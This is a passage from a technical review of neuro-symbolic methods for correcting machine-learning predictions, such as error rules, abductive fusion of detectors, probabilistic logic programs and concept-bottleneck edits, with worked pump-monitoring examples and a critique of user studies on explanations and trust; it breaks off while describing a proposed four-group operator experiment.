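| System | Problems sent to GPT-4o | DRAW-1K correct | GSM-8K correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, one attempt | None | 75.2% | 52.2% |
| Phi-3, vote among solvable attempts | None | 81.9% | 61.7% |
| Phi-3 with error rules | 36% / 43% | 85.7% | 74.4% |
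| Phi-3 with CRITIC | 100% | 91.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o alone | 100% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

A fair test of the rules compares them with sending the same number of problems to GPT-4o at random. The system already makes ten attempts at each problem, so the baseline should start from the accuracy of their vote. Sending a random 36 per cent of the algebra problems should then give about 81.9 + 0.36 × (91.4 − 81.9) = 85.3 per cent, while the rules reached 85.7. On the school problems, random selection should give 71.2 per cent, while the rules reached 74.4. Using the rules to choose problems therefore helped by about three points on the school problems but only about 0.4 on the algebra problems. The language models date from 2024, so the costs and scores would be different today, but the comparison with random selection applies to any pair of models.

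The rules are also used to advise the model on its revision. For example, if a rule flags a system with many equations, the prompt may suggest using fewer. But a difficult problem may need that many. Yang and colleagues chose such conditions because complex equations usually belong to difficult problems, and the learned rule shows only that errors are more common in these cases. In their tests, prompts with advice for the specific case worked better than fixed prompts, and the revision seldom made a correct answer wrong.

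### Rules that take over from an uncertain classifier

*Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (Wielinga and Heyninck, 2025) uses rules about the patient instead of rules about the predictor's errors. The FOLD-R++ algorithm learns these as default rules with exceptions. One rule predicts kidney disease whenever a patient's serum creatinine is above 1.2. The hybrid requires no changes to the classifier. It keeps the classifier's answer when the classifier's confidence is above 0.6 and otherwise uses the answer from the rules.

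They tested four kinds of classifier on five public datasets, with ten random splits of each into training and test data. Of the 20 combinations, six improved significantly and two became significantly worse:

| Dataset | Classifier | Classifier alone | Hybrid | Rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism screening | Support vector machine | 72.6% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| *E. coli* proteins | Support vector machine | 57.1% | 87.5% | 95.2% |
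| Heart disease | Support vector machine | 63.5% | 71.3% | 74.3% |
| *E. coli* proteins | Neural network | 92.5% | 94.7% | 95.2% |
| Kidney disease | Support vector machine | 91.4% | 93.1% | 62.0% |
| Breast cancer | Neural network | 93.6% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Autism screening | Random forest | 97.4% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| Breast cancer | Random forest | 96.4% | 95.5% | 94.4% |

In four of the six improvements, however, the rules alone (last column) did at least as well as the hybrid, so the classifier could have been left out. Kidney disease was the only dataset on which the hybrid clearly beat both the classifier and the rules. The rules did not significantly improve the most accurate classifier on any dataset.

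The largest statistical effect was on autism screening, where the rules corrected a support vector machine that had learned nothing. Its reported accuracy of 72.6 per cent and F1 score of 84.1 per cent are the same as those from giving everyone the more common label. Better settings might have improved it more than the rules did. The significance tests also overstate the evidence, because the ten splits reuse the same patients and their results are not independent.

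The rules never changed the nearest-neighbour classifier's predictions on any dataset. Its confidence is the share of neighbours with the winning label. With the usual five neighbours and two labels, that share is at least 0.6, so it was probably never low enough for the rules to take over. The same confidence threshold therefore means different things for different classifiers, and it works as intended only if their confidence is calibrated. The rules also can't correct errors made with confidence above the threshold.

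When the classifier and the rules disagree, the explanation can support the wrong answer. In one breast cancer case, the neural network correctly predicted a malignant tumour with a confidence near 1, while the rules gave "benign". The hybrid kept the network's correct prediction, but the only available explanation supported "benign". A display should show such a case as a disagreement and not present the rules' derivation as a reason for the prediction.

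### Choosing which predictors to accept

Erasing doubtful labels lowers recall, but if a plant has several predictors, another one may supply the missing label. It is then hard to decide which predictors to accept when they contradict each other. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025) treats this choice as a search for the largest set of outputs that stays within a limit on contradictions. "Abductive" here means that the system seeks the set of trusted outputs that best accounts for what the predictors reported.

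Suppose two detectors examine six pumps, and a dash means that a detector returned nothing:

| Pump | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | leaking | leaking | dry | dry | dry | – |
| Detector B | leaking | – | leaking | dry | – | dry |

The system accepts or rejects all of a detector's outputs with a given label. Accepting everything gives seven different labels for six pumps, with a contradiction about pump 3. If the limit is zero, the system must reject either A's "dry" labels or B's "leaking" labels. Rejecting A's "dry" labels leaves five labels and none for pump 5, while rejecting B's "leaking" labels leaves one for each of the six pumps. The system therefore rejects B's "leaking" labels and reports pump 3 as dry.

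It makes this choice by counting labels, so it would do the same if B were right about pump 3. The learned error rules are meant to reduce this risk by removing doubtful outputs first. If the limit allows one contradiction, the system accepts everything, and a tie-breaker gives pump 3 the label from the more confident detector. An exact solver can find the best choice, and a faster greedy search usually finds one nearly as good.

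The experiment used simulated aerial pictures of a city. Six detectors were each trained in one kind of weather, such as fog or snow, and 15 test sets mixed several kinds at different strengths. Compared with the best single detector, the exact method gave average relative gains of about 13.6 per cent in F1 and about 16.6 per cent in accuracy. Average F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.47. Always taking the most confident detector's label gave only 0.37, so the improvement came from choosing which outputs to accept.

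Two features of the experiment make the result less impressive. The majority vote used for comparison was a weak baseline, scoring 0.20 on average, well below a typical single detector. The researchers also used the correct answers to match each detector's boxes to the real objects in the picture before the reasoning began. A system in use would have to work out without those answers which boxes show the same object and which show nothing.

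### The follow-up: a tie on clean data

Leiva, Ma and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer detectors and better voting methods in *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*. On the first dataset, the best voting method, which counts only the detectors that found the object, had an average F1 score of 0.636, against 0.632 for the exact abductive method and 0.55 for the best single detector. Abduction therefore still outperformed the single detectors, but an ordinary vote did just as well. On a second dataset, of vehicles photographed in colour and infrared, abduction and voting tied at 0.672, just below the infrared detector alone at 0.680.

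The new method, abduction, outperformed voting when the researchers corrupted the labels. They made three of the six detectors report the same wrong label for each object with a chosen probability. At a probability of 0.9, abduction scored 0.42 and the best vote scored 0.35. At probabilities of 0.4 and above, abduction matched or beat the vote on every test set. In a plant, the nearest equivalent would be several cameras that share a faulty software update. This advantage matters if such failures are likely, but the test assumes a severe and very specific kind of failure.

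The follow-up also removed "ghosts", detections that matched no real object, before comparing the methods on the weather pictures. Suppose there are 100 real objects, and a system labels 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, misses 30, and reports 40 that do not exist. Its precision is 60/110 = 0.55 and its F1 score is 0.57. Without the ghosts, precision rises to 60/70 = 0.86 and F1 to 0.71. The published scores therefore measure how well each method names real objects and overstate how well it would work in use, where nobody can remove the ghosts in advance.

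This may also affect which method performs better. A ghost that only one detector reports contradicts nothing, so a method that accepts as many consistent labels as possible will keep it unless an error rule removes it. A strict vote would reject it. On the vehicle pictures, where the scores did include ghosts, the strict vote had higher precision than abduction (0.96 against 0.79), but abduction found more of the real vehicles (58 per cent against 48).

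The error rules seem to have contributed little to any of this. The follow-up replaced hand-written conditions with a random forest that estimates, from a detector's internal numbers, how likely a detection is to be wrong. On average it found only 19 per cent of errors, though 74 per cent of its flags were right. On one test set, the old and new rules together flagged 8,673 detections, and both flagged only 405 of them. The final F1 scores still differed by less than 0.002, so the flags probably have little effect on the score. The new condition is also harder to understand, because a reader would still need to know why the forest's error score is high.

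### Keeping the error rate

Most of these rules are not probabilistic. Shakarian and colleagues use probabilities to analyse what a rule does, but the rule either erases a label or keeps it. Lee and colleagues list this as a shortcoming of their system. The abductive method uses the detectors' confidence only to break ties, whereas the credal method described earlier turns disagreement between detectors into a range of probabilities.

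A yes-or-no flag discards useful information. The records show that a "leaking" label is right 40 per cent of the time in the rain and 84 per cent of the time otherwise, and a probabilistic logic program can use both numbers:

```
0.40  :: leaking(X) :- predicted(X, leaking), rain(X).
0.844 :: leaking(X) :- predicted(X, leaking), \+ rain(X).
```

Now the four real leaks in the rain keep a probability of 0.40 instead of disappearing, and Bayesian updating can raise it if, for example, the pressure is falling. The engineer should collect more rainy photographs before relying on that number, because with only ten, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.69.

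## Correcting predictions with evidence and human edits

Learning an error rule requires many past mistakes, but a single new finding can also correct a forecast if the program links the finding to the forecast. When a technician finds a fault in pump 7, the pump program raises the expected temperature from 84 to 86.1 °C. When the technician finds no fault, the program lowers it to 83.4 °C.

### From a fault back to a temperature

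The pump always has a fault above 90 °C, and has one below it with probability 0.15. That threshold is 1.5 standard deviations above the forecast, so the average temperatures on its two sides are

$$E[T\mid T>90]=84+4\,\frac{\varphi(1.5)}{1-\Phi(1.5)}=84+4\times\frac{0.1295}{0.0668}=91.75$$

$$E[T\mid T\le 90]=84-4\,\frac{\varphi(1.5)}{\Phi(1.5)}=84-4\times\frac{0.1295}{0.9332}=83.44$$

where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. Given a confirmed fault, heat has probability 0.324, as before, so

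$$E[T\mid \text{fault}]=0.324\times91.75+0.676\times83.44=86.1$$

If there is no fault, the pump can't be hot, so only the lower average of 83.4 °C remains.

The figure of 86.1 °C is an average of two different cases. The pump is probably below 90 °C, at about 83 °C, but there is a 32 per cent chance that it is above 90 °C, at about 92 °C. A display should show both cases. If the technician also finds that the faulty pump isn't vibrating, heat is the only remaining explanation and the expected temperature rises to 91.75 °C. If the pump is both vibrating and worn, those symptoms already explain the fault and the expected temperature returns to 84 °C.

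A wrong rule makes the forecast worse. If heat has nothing to do with faults in this plant, faulty pumps with this forecast still average 84 °C, and the update moves the forecast 2.1 °C away from that average. The root-mean-square error for these pumps then rises from 4.0 to 4.5 °C. If the rule is right, the same update reduces the error from 5.4 to 4.9 °C. If cold causes the faults, perhaps because the lubricant thickens, the update moves the forecast in the wrong direction. An engineer can check whether the update helps by comparing the errors of the original and updated forecasts for past faulty pumps with measured temperatures.

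### Labelling connected objects together

Evidence can also come from neighbouring objects. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Probabilistic Reasoning on Graph Data*, Pojer, Passerini and colleagues (2025) put graph neural networks inside relational Bayesian networks, which define one set of conditional distributions for all the objects in a graph.

A graph neural network gives each node a list of numbers. In each layer, it adds up the neighbours' lists, multiplies the result by learned weights and applies a nonlinear function. A softmax then turns the final list into a probability for each label, given the node attributes and the connections. The neural network can therefore serve unchanged as a conditional distribution in the Bayesian network. Pojer and colleagues either translate it into the Bayesian network's language or call the original PyTorch model. They prove that the translation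 gives the same outputs, but training the translated version took 84 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 0.002 seconds in PyTorch.

The neural network labels each node separately, even when its neighbours' labels would help. Suppose it gives pump 1 a 0.9 probability of being hot and pump 2 a 0.4 probability. The pumps share a cooling line, so the engineer adds a binary variable that is true with probability 0.9 if their labels agree and 0.2 if they differ, then sets it to true as evidence.

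| Pump 1 | Pump 2 | Network alone | Multiplied by the probability of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Hot | 0.36 | 0.324 |
| Hot | Cool | 0.54 | 0.108 |
| Cool | Hot | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| Cool | Cool | 0.06 | 0.054 |

The most probable joint labelling changes from "hot, cool" to "hot, hot". This corrects pump 2's label if the pumps heat up together and makes it wrong if they don't.

Pojer and colleagues use a more flexible version. From the labelled nodes they estimate what share of each node's neighbours should have the same label as the node, and this evidence makes labellings that match these shares more probable. A greedy search then looks for the most probable labelling. On one artificial grid of 1,024 nodes, where neighbours tended to agree in some areas and differ in others, the search raised the accuracy of a standard graph neural network (GCN) from 71.9 to 93.3 per cent. NeuPSL,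 which combines neural networks with probabilistic soft logic and used one rule for the whole grid, reached 61.3 per cent. On a grid where neighbours nearly always agreed, NeuPSL did slightly better than the greedy search, with 93.2 per cent against 90.8.

The table shows accuracy on five of the nine real datasets for the GCN and for GGCN, a network designed to handle neighbours that differ.

| Dataset | GCN alone | GCN, joint labelling | GGCN alone | GGCN, joint labelling |
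|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 48.2% | 68.2% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| Squirrel | 35.4% | 59.3% | 31.7% | 37.0% |
| CiteSeer | 74.9% | 79.6% | 76.9% | 81.8% |
| Cora | 86.5% | 89.2% | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| PubMed | 86.8% | 82.2% | 89.1% | 80.8% |

Joint labelling helped both networks on every dataset except PubMed. Pojer and colleagues suggest that when a network is already close to its best, the evidence overrides correct predictions. That can't be the whole reason, because joint labelling helped the GCN on Cora, where it was about as accurate as on PubMed and neighbours' labels agree about as often. PubMed is the largest of the nine graphs, with 19,717 nodes, so the greedy search may also have found poor labellings. The search is also slow, taking about 70 minutes per run on CiteSeer, compared with 45 seconds for NeuPSL.

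The same query can help with planning. Pojer and colleagues modelled a farming area in Iowa with 676 plots and 23 stretches of water. A graph neural network predicts water pollution from the crops, and a hand-written formula computes the profit. To produce a plan, they set "clean and profitable" as evidence and query the most probable crops. As profit gets more weight, corn replaces pasture, first where the network predicts the least pollution. The network predicts the pollution level correctly only 61 per cent of the time, and it learned from 14 crop scenarios. The search may favour crop combinations whose pollution the network underestimates, so a planner should run the recommended crops through the original water simulator before using them.

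### Learning a detector's error rates without labels

The corrections described so far rely on known probabilities. *Learning a metacognition for object perception* (Berke, Belledonne and Jara-Ettinger, 2020) shows how to infer a detector's error rates and the true scene together, using only the detector's reports. The paper's model, MetaGen, gives each kind of object a miss rate and a false-alarm rate, and assumes that the objects in a scene stay the same from one picture to the next.

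Consider five photographs of the same pump, with the leak detector reporting a leak in two of them. A majority vote would call the pump dry. But suppose the detector misses 60 per cent of leaks and raises a false alarm in only 5 per cent of photographs of dry pumps. The likelihood ratio is then

$$\frac{0.4^2\times0.6^3}{0.05^2\times0.95^3}=16$$

If one pump in ten leaks, the probability of a leak given the five reports is 0.64. If the miss rate and false-alarm rate were both 0.3, it would be only 0.05.

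The rates can be estimated from the reports because the detector's errors form a pattern across many pumps. The detector reports leaks in about 40 per cent of the photographs of some pumps and about 5 per cent of the photographs of the others. These two groups can be used to estimate both rates and to identify which pumps are probably leaking. The pattern would equally fit a detector that reports leaks mostly on dry pumps, so the builder needs a prior assumption to rule that out. MetaGen estimates the rates and scenes together by keeping many candidate combinations and giving more weight to those that better predict the reports.

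In simulations with 35,000 artificial detectors, MetaGen identified scenes with 85.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.3 per cent for a majority vote. The gap was much wider for noisy detectors. At its widest, MetaGen's accuracy was 58.9 per cent and the majority vote's was 19.2 per cent. These tests favour MetaGen because the artificial detectors made errors independently in each picture, which matches the model's assumptions. In a real plant, a reflection that looks like a leak in all five photographs would cause the system to infer that the pump is leaking.

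Berke, Azerbayev and colleagues tested the successor, MetaCOG (preprint 2021, published 2024), under harder conditions. MetaCOG places objects in three-dimensional space and uses known camera positions, so it doesn't count an object outside the picture as one the detector missed. They paired it with three real detectors in simulated rooms. As a control, they ran the same model with fixed error rates instead of learned ones.

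| Detector | Accuracy alone | With fixed rates | With learned rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| DETR | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

With fixed rates, the model made Faster R-CNN's output worse, much as a wrong rule worsens the temperature forecast. Learning the rates barely helped with DETR, possibly because the fixed rates were already about right. Berke and colleagues also retrained Faster R-CNN with MetaCOG's inferred scenes as labels, which improved the detector without human labelling. Running MetaCOG on the retrained detector improved the results further. The rooms contained one model of each kind of object, so the gains might be smaller with real photographs.

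### Repairing an explanation

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Small malicious changes to an image can corrupt the predicted concepts while leaving the label unchanged. For example, the model may still recognise a dog but give "wings" as a reason. *Factor Graph-Based Interpretable Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents AGAIN, a system that aims to repair such explanations.

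AGAIN uses a factor graph, which connects variables to the rules that mention them. Each rule states that two concepts, or a concept and a label, must occur together or must not, and each has a weight. The repair works as follows:

1. The bottleneck model predicts the concepts and the label.
2. AGAIN adds up the weights of the rules that these predictions satisfy, and compares the resulting probability with the highest one possible.
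3. If the probability is too low, AGAIN considers each broken rule and tries switching its concepts on or off. It picks the change that most increases the total weight of satisfied rules.
4. It combines these changes and predicts the label again from the repaired concepts.

Li and colleagues tested this on bird photographs with perturbations that the models had not seen in training. Under the strongest perturbations, AGAIN got 93.9 per cent of the concepts right, while an ordinary bottleneck model retrained to resist attacks got 80.4 per cent. The repair therefore improved the explanations but not the predictions, since both models named the right species 59.6 per cent of the time.

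This result is likely because AGAIN takes the predicted label as correct and changes the concepts to fit it, so predicting the label again from those concepts will usually return the same label. If a model wrongly predicted a fault in a pump that is cool, steady and unworn, and a rule required faulty pumps to be hot, AGAIN would mark the pump as hot and give the operator a convincing reason for a false alarm. Li and colleagues acknowledge that wrong labels lead to wrong repairs. On the bird photographs, about two labels in five were wrong, and the concepts may have stayed accurate only because similar species share most of their features.

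The original contradiction is more useful for correcting errors than the repaired explanation. If a model predicts a fault in a cool, steady pump, somebody should check both the concepts and the label.

### When people edit concepts

A technician can correct a concept directly, for instance by changing "worn" to "not worn" after an inspection. *Measuring What Matters*, a 2026 paper on synthetic benchmarks, defines the benefit of these corrections as accuracy after people edit up to a fixed number of concepts, minus accuracy before.

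In an ordinary bottleneck model, editing a concept changes the label but not the other concepts, so if a bad reading has corrupted several related concepts, the technician has to fix them one at a time. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) addresses this by modelling how concepts vary together. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lets the user choose between edits that affect only the label and edits that spread to other concepts. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), editing a concept changes only the concepts downstream of it in a causal graph, which improved accuracy on those concepts with fewer edits. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) compiles a causal graph into a circuit that computes the effects of edits exactly.

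Spreading an edit only downstream can give wrong probabilities when the edit records an observed fact. Suppose one pump in five has a bad bearing. A pump with a bad bearing vibrates with probability 0.9 and runs hot with probability 0.2. For other pumps, these probabilities are 0.15 and 0.034. Overall, vibration has probability 0.30 and heat 0.067, as before. If a technician observes vibration, the probability of a bad bearing rises to 0.6 and the probability of heat doubles to 0.13. An edit that spreads only downstream treats the vibration as an intervention and leaves the probability of heat at 0.067, so the builder should enter inspection results as evidence instead.

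Simulated edits often produce large gains. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested them on images from the 20 classes the model most often got wrong, adding one concept to each image's text description. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 points. However, the added concept was the one most typical of the correct class, so the edit revealed part of the answer. A technician who doesn't yet know whether a pump has a fault can't choose edits that way.

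*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a broader test on ImageNet, in which the researchers strengthened every concept that annotators had marked as present. Accuracy rose from 81.74 to 87.06 per cent. When they shuffled the concepts so that the edits no longer matched the images, accuracy fell slightly to 81.08 per cent, which shows that the content of the edits mattered. The correct edits also made 2.67 per cent of the previously right predictions wrong. Per 1,000 images, they corrected about 75 predictions and spoiled about 22.

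A correct edit can make the final prediction worse in at least two ways. First, it can remove an error that was cancelling another. Suppose a network swaps two concepts, as in a reasoning shortcut, and labels a vibrating, unworn pump as steady and worn. The pump program correctly finds no fault. If the technician corrects only the vibration, the pump appears to be both vibrating and worn, and the program reports a fault that doesn't exist.

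The other is leakage, in which the exact value of a concept carries extra information about the label. A network might output 0.7 for "worn" on one kind of faulty pump and 0.9 on another, and the label predictor may learn to rely on the difference. Replacing both values with 1 removes that difference. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaced groups of concepts with their true values, one group after another. Models trained to limit leakage improved steadily, but some models that trained the concepts and labels together lost accuracy partway through.

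The choice of which concepts to correct also matters. If a model wrongly classifies a pump as steady and unworn, correcting either concept alone won't reveal the fault, so a method that ranks concepts one at a time may miss the pair. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses small trees to find such combinations. On text data, choosing concepts with a linear model worked worse than choosing them at random.

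Software that already had the correct concepts made nearly all these edits. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had people make the edits. Twelve participants with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions, and 104 other people played blackjack with a model's advice. Seven of the 12 experts made 93 edits in total, and 23 of the 52 blackjack players who could edit made 243. Only 14 of the experts' edits and 29 of the players' edits changed the model's predicted label. Participants made many of the edits to see how the model would respond rather than to correct it.

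The edits did not significantly improve accuracy on either task, and showing the concepts without allowing edits had a similar effect. With so few experts, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Furby and colleagues mention an earlier recommender system where users' edits improved accuracy by 20 to 47 per cent. Those users were correcting a description of their own interests, about which they had information the model lacked. In a plant, edits are therefore most likely to help when they come from an inspection that was not available to the predictor, rather than from a second look at the same readings.

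### Training on labels with a known bias

Inspection records can be wrong too, and a predictor trained on them will learn their errors. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, write down how the true labels turn into the recorded ones, and train the predictor through that program. Suppose the night shift fails to record 30 per cent of faults:

```
nn(m_fault, [X]) :: fault(X).
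0.30 :: missed(X) :- night(X).

recorded(X) :- fault(X), \+ missed(X).
```

The network `m_fault` estimates the probability of a real fault, but the training data contain only `recorded`. If the night shift records faults in 14 per cent of pumps with certain readings, a network trained directly on the records learns a probability of 0.14. A network trained through the program learns 0.20 instead, because 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.14. After training, the engineer can remove the program and use the network alone.

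The 30 per cent miss rate has to come from outside these records. A miss rate of 50 per cent and a fault probability of 0.28 would also give 0.14, so training on the records can't determine both the miss rate and the network. Adriaensen and colleagues estimate such probabilities from background knowledge or from a small sample with both true and recorded labels. In simulations with a bias probability of 0.3, the network was most accurate when the program used the correct value, but small errors in that value made little difference.

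They also tested the method on records of 856 students. The true labels showed who had passed an exam, and the biased labels came from people whom earlier researchers had primed to underestimate male students. Against the true labels, the method had a higher F1 score than three other ways of reducing bias, but a lower score than a network trained on the true labels. Programs that modelled fewer kinds of bias worked better than the full one, perhaps because too few students had failed the exam to give reliable estimates of every parameter.

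However, the other methods appeared better when measured against the biased labels. An engineer who tests a corrected predictor on uncorrected records could therefore reject it because of predictions that are correct.

Many fairness methods instead force the predictor to give both groups the same rate of positive predictions. In the plant, that would hide a real difference if pumps do fail more often at night. Adriaensen and colleagues showed in simulations that their method can remove the recording bias and keep the real difference if the program describes the bias correctly.

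The method also works on images. In a collection of celebrity photographs, many images were mislabelled for whether the mouth was slightly open, and the errors were associated with smiling, blurring and high cheekbones. Training on cleaned labels improved the F1 score by about 10 per cent. The program recovered part of that gain using the original labels, and modelling all three associations together worked much better than modelling one.

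Inspecting some of the night shift's pumps a second time would give an estimate of how often that shift misses faults. If inspectors find 40 faults and the night shift had recorded 28 of them, the estimated miss rate is 0.30, give or take 0.07. Correcting for a miss rate in that range would give the network a fault probability between 0.18 and 0.22, which is closer to the true 0.20 than the 0.14 it would learn from the uncorrected records.

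## Testing whether the hybrid helps its users

A more accurate probability helps a plant only if its operators make better decisions with it, and researchers have rarely tested whether explanations help them do so. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026), in *Symbols and Neurons*, reviewed work from January 2017 to June 2025 that uses rules, logic or other symbols to explain or constrain deep neural networks. They started with about 50,000 records, examined 393 full texts and kept 273 studies. Of these, 79 are about extracting rules or similar models from a trained network, 71 about using symbolic knowledge to train one, and 123 about building symbolic reasoning into the prediction itself. Stan and colleagues describe studies with human subjects as scarce and evaluation methods as inconsistent.

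The same review lists 37 examples from ten fields and the impact reported for each. Typical impacts are readable reasons for credit decisions and triage logic that agrees with experts' criteria. All 37 describe a model or its explanations rather than a measured change in what people decided.

An explanation might improve an operator's understanding of the reasoning, their trust in it, their decisions, or their ability to notice when the output is wrong. A gain in one doesn't guarantee a gain in the others. For example, if the system reports a fault in a working pump, a clear explanation could increase the operator's understanding and trust while making the false alarm harder to spot.

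### Understanding

The strongest results are about users' understanding. Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) taught people the basics of Bayesian networks and then asked 124 of them about two small invented networks (*Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*). In one network, visiting a beach and using a sunscreen affect the risk of a fictitious skin condition. The researchers randomly assigned people to see a written explanation, a coloured and animated one, both, or neither.

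Each odds ratio in the table is a group's odds of answering correctly divided by the odds for the group without explanations. For example, if the group without explanations succeeded 30 per cent of the time, an odds ratio of 10 would mean the other group succeeded 81 per cent of the time.

| Question | Written | Visual | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does one finding change the conclusion? | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
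| How does one finding alter the effect of another? | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| How much of the effect travels along a given path? | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

These are large gains, but people could read the answers to such questions directly from the explanation. Nyberg and colleagues detected no benefit on questions about paths that required a further inference, although they asked only three. The comparison also favoured the explanations, because the test screens did not let people enter findings or inspect the probability tables, as ordinary Bayesian network software does. With those functions, the group without explanations could have worked out some of the answers.

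Other researchers have asked people to rate their own understanding. In *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (2024), 21 people with backgrounds in computer science or engineering rated three explanations of a lung disease network from 1 to 5. A step-by-step account of how the evidence changed the probabilities scored 4.1 for helping them understand, compared with 3.24 for a plain statement of the change and 3.15 for an earlier method designed for clinicians.

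However, the preferred account is approximate. In tests on seven networks, the probabilities implied by its steps differed from those of a standard inference algorithm by 0.07 to 0.14 on average. An error of 0.10 would make the pump's fault probability appear to be 0.11 or 0.31, and helpfulness ratings wouldn't reveal the error.

How well users understand an explanation also depends on its form. In *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (2021), 13 of 20 participants could draw no conclusion from an explanation laid out as a table, while one written as a scenario left the fewest doubts. Orlowska, in a thesis at the University of Pavia, reports that hospital clinicians found a Bayesian network explanation unhelpful and too much effort to follow, and preferred SHAP's feature scores. A builder therefore can't assume that operators will find a network readable because engineers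 do.

### Trust

People often report more trust after reading an explanation. In *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín recruited 124 people and analysed the answers of 88. They excluded most of the others for doing poorly on a quiz about the basics. Each person saw a prediction about a car accident, first without an explanation and then with a step-by-step one. Most agreed that the explanation increased their trust.

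This is weak evidence of an effect, because the study had no control group and the questions before and after the explanation differed. Some participants also noticed that the words didn't match the numbers. In one scenario, the probability of severe damage rose from 12.8 to 55.3 per cent, but the text at the end of one of the two explanatory paths described the increase as weak.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) describes a better-controlled comparison, though not of Bayesian networks. Participants received no explanation, feature-importance scores, or one of two kinds of counterfactual. If a model raised an alarm about a pump, for example, a point counterfactual might be that the alarm would stop if the current were 11 amperes, and an interval counterfactual that it would stop at any current below 12. Only interval counterfactuals significantly improved both understanding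 of the model and "demonstrated trust", which the researchers measured in a separate task. Greater trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable enough to justify it.

### Decisions

In a pilot of the earlier method for clinicians, 16 clinicians assessed ten trauma patients' risk of a clotting disorder. They judged each case from the patient's data, then again after seeing a Bayesian network's prediction, which came with an explanation in half the cases. The explanation did not significantly increase their trust. For patients who had the disorder, clinicians rated the risk higher when they had the explanation (p = 0.048), but this was one of several tests and could be due to chance. Their planned next steps did not change.

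The pilot couldn't show whether explanations help people catch errors, because the organisers had selected only cases that the network predicted correctly.

In *Early clinical evaluation of a machine-learning system for risk prediction*, Marsden, Perkins and colleagues (2025) tested a Bayesian network for the same disorder at two air ambulance sites in England. They analysed 184 assessments of 135 patients by 51 expert clinicians. The network ranked patients by risk about as well as the clinicians did, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.83 (p = 0.33), and its probabilities were better calibrated. Clinicians who saw its output showed "potential for improvement" over those who did not.

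That study is much closer to real use of a readable model than an online survey is. But it compared clinicians with and without the network's output, so it doesn't isolate the effect of explaining that output. It also measured predictions, and a better prediction helps a patient only if it leads to better treatment. For pumps, the equivalent evidence would be fewer breakdowns or fewer needless inspections. The earlier trial in which dermatology experts and blackjack players could see and edit a model's concepts did measure decisions, and found no significant gain.

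### Noticing the model's mistakes

Explanations can make people worse at noticing errors. Stan and colleagues list greater trust among the benefits of symbolic explanations, but they also describe experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) with 3,800 participants. Participants who could see how a model worked were less able to detect and correct its large mistakes than those who could not. One reason seems to have been too much information. Another was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees.

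This result doesn't apply directly to every hybrid. The pump's two short proofs contain much less information than a long rule list, and one of them might draw attention to a bad reading. But the result does mean we can't assume that a readable model makes its errors visible. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) summarises six earlier experiments that varied the number of rules, the number of terms and the use of new concepts in an explanation. The experiments mainly measured accuracy and response time, and did not directly evaluate whether people relied on the system too much.

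Testing whether explanations lead users to trust wrong outputs requires including some wrong outputs in the test. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), each participant judged eight answers from a language model, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The same design would work for a pump hybrid.

### A test with four groups

To find out whether a particular hybrid helps, an engineer could randomly divide the plant's operators into four groups and give them the same cases with different screens. For pump 7, the screens would show:

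| Group | Information on the screen |
|---|---|
| Predictor alone | Forecast 84 °C |
| Predictor with calibrated confidence | Forecast 84 °C, with a 6.7 per cent chance of exceeding 90 °C |
| Hybrid's answer | Fault probability 20.7 per cent |
| Hybrid's answer with explanation | Fault probability 20.7 per cent. Possible reasons: vibration with wear (15 per cent), heat forecast by the regressor (6.7 per cent) |

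Each screen also recommends whether to inspect the pump. The first two recommend an inspection if the forecast is above 90 °C, and the other two if the fault probability is above 0.40. Pump 7 exceeds neither threshold, so all four recommend leaving it running.

The last two groups see the same answers, so a difference between them is the effect of the explanation. Likewise, a difference between the first two is the effect of the confidence figure. Comparing the second group with the third shows whether the rules add anything to a well-calibrated forecast. Probabilities should have the same format throughout, since wording and charts may also affect judgement. *Presenting predictions and performance of probabilistic models for clinical decision support* describes a test of such formats with trauma clinicians.

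Every operator should also get a file of sensor readings and technicians' notes, because operators can't catch an error without evidence that contradicts it. They first decide from the file alone, then see the screen and decide again, so the engineer can count how often they abandon a right decision after seeing a wrong recommendation. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), participants likewise classified an image themselves before seeing an explanation of a model's prediction.

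The engineer then plants errors of at least three kinds:

- **A wrong forecast.** A stuck sensor leads the regressor to forecast 84 °C for a pump that is really at 97 °C. All four screens wrongly recommend leaving it running, although the notes mention a scorching casing.
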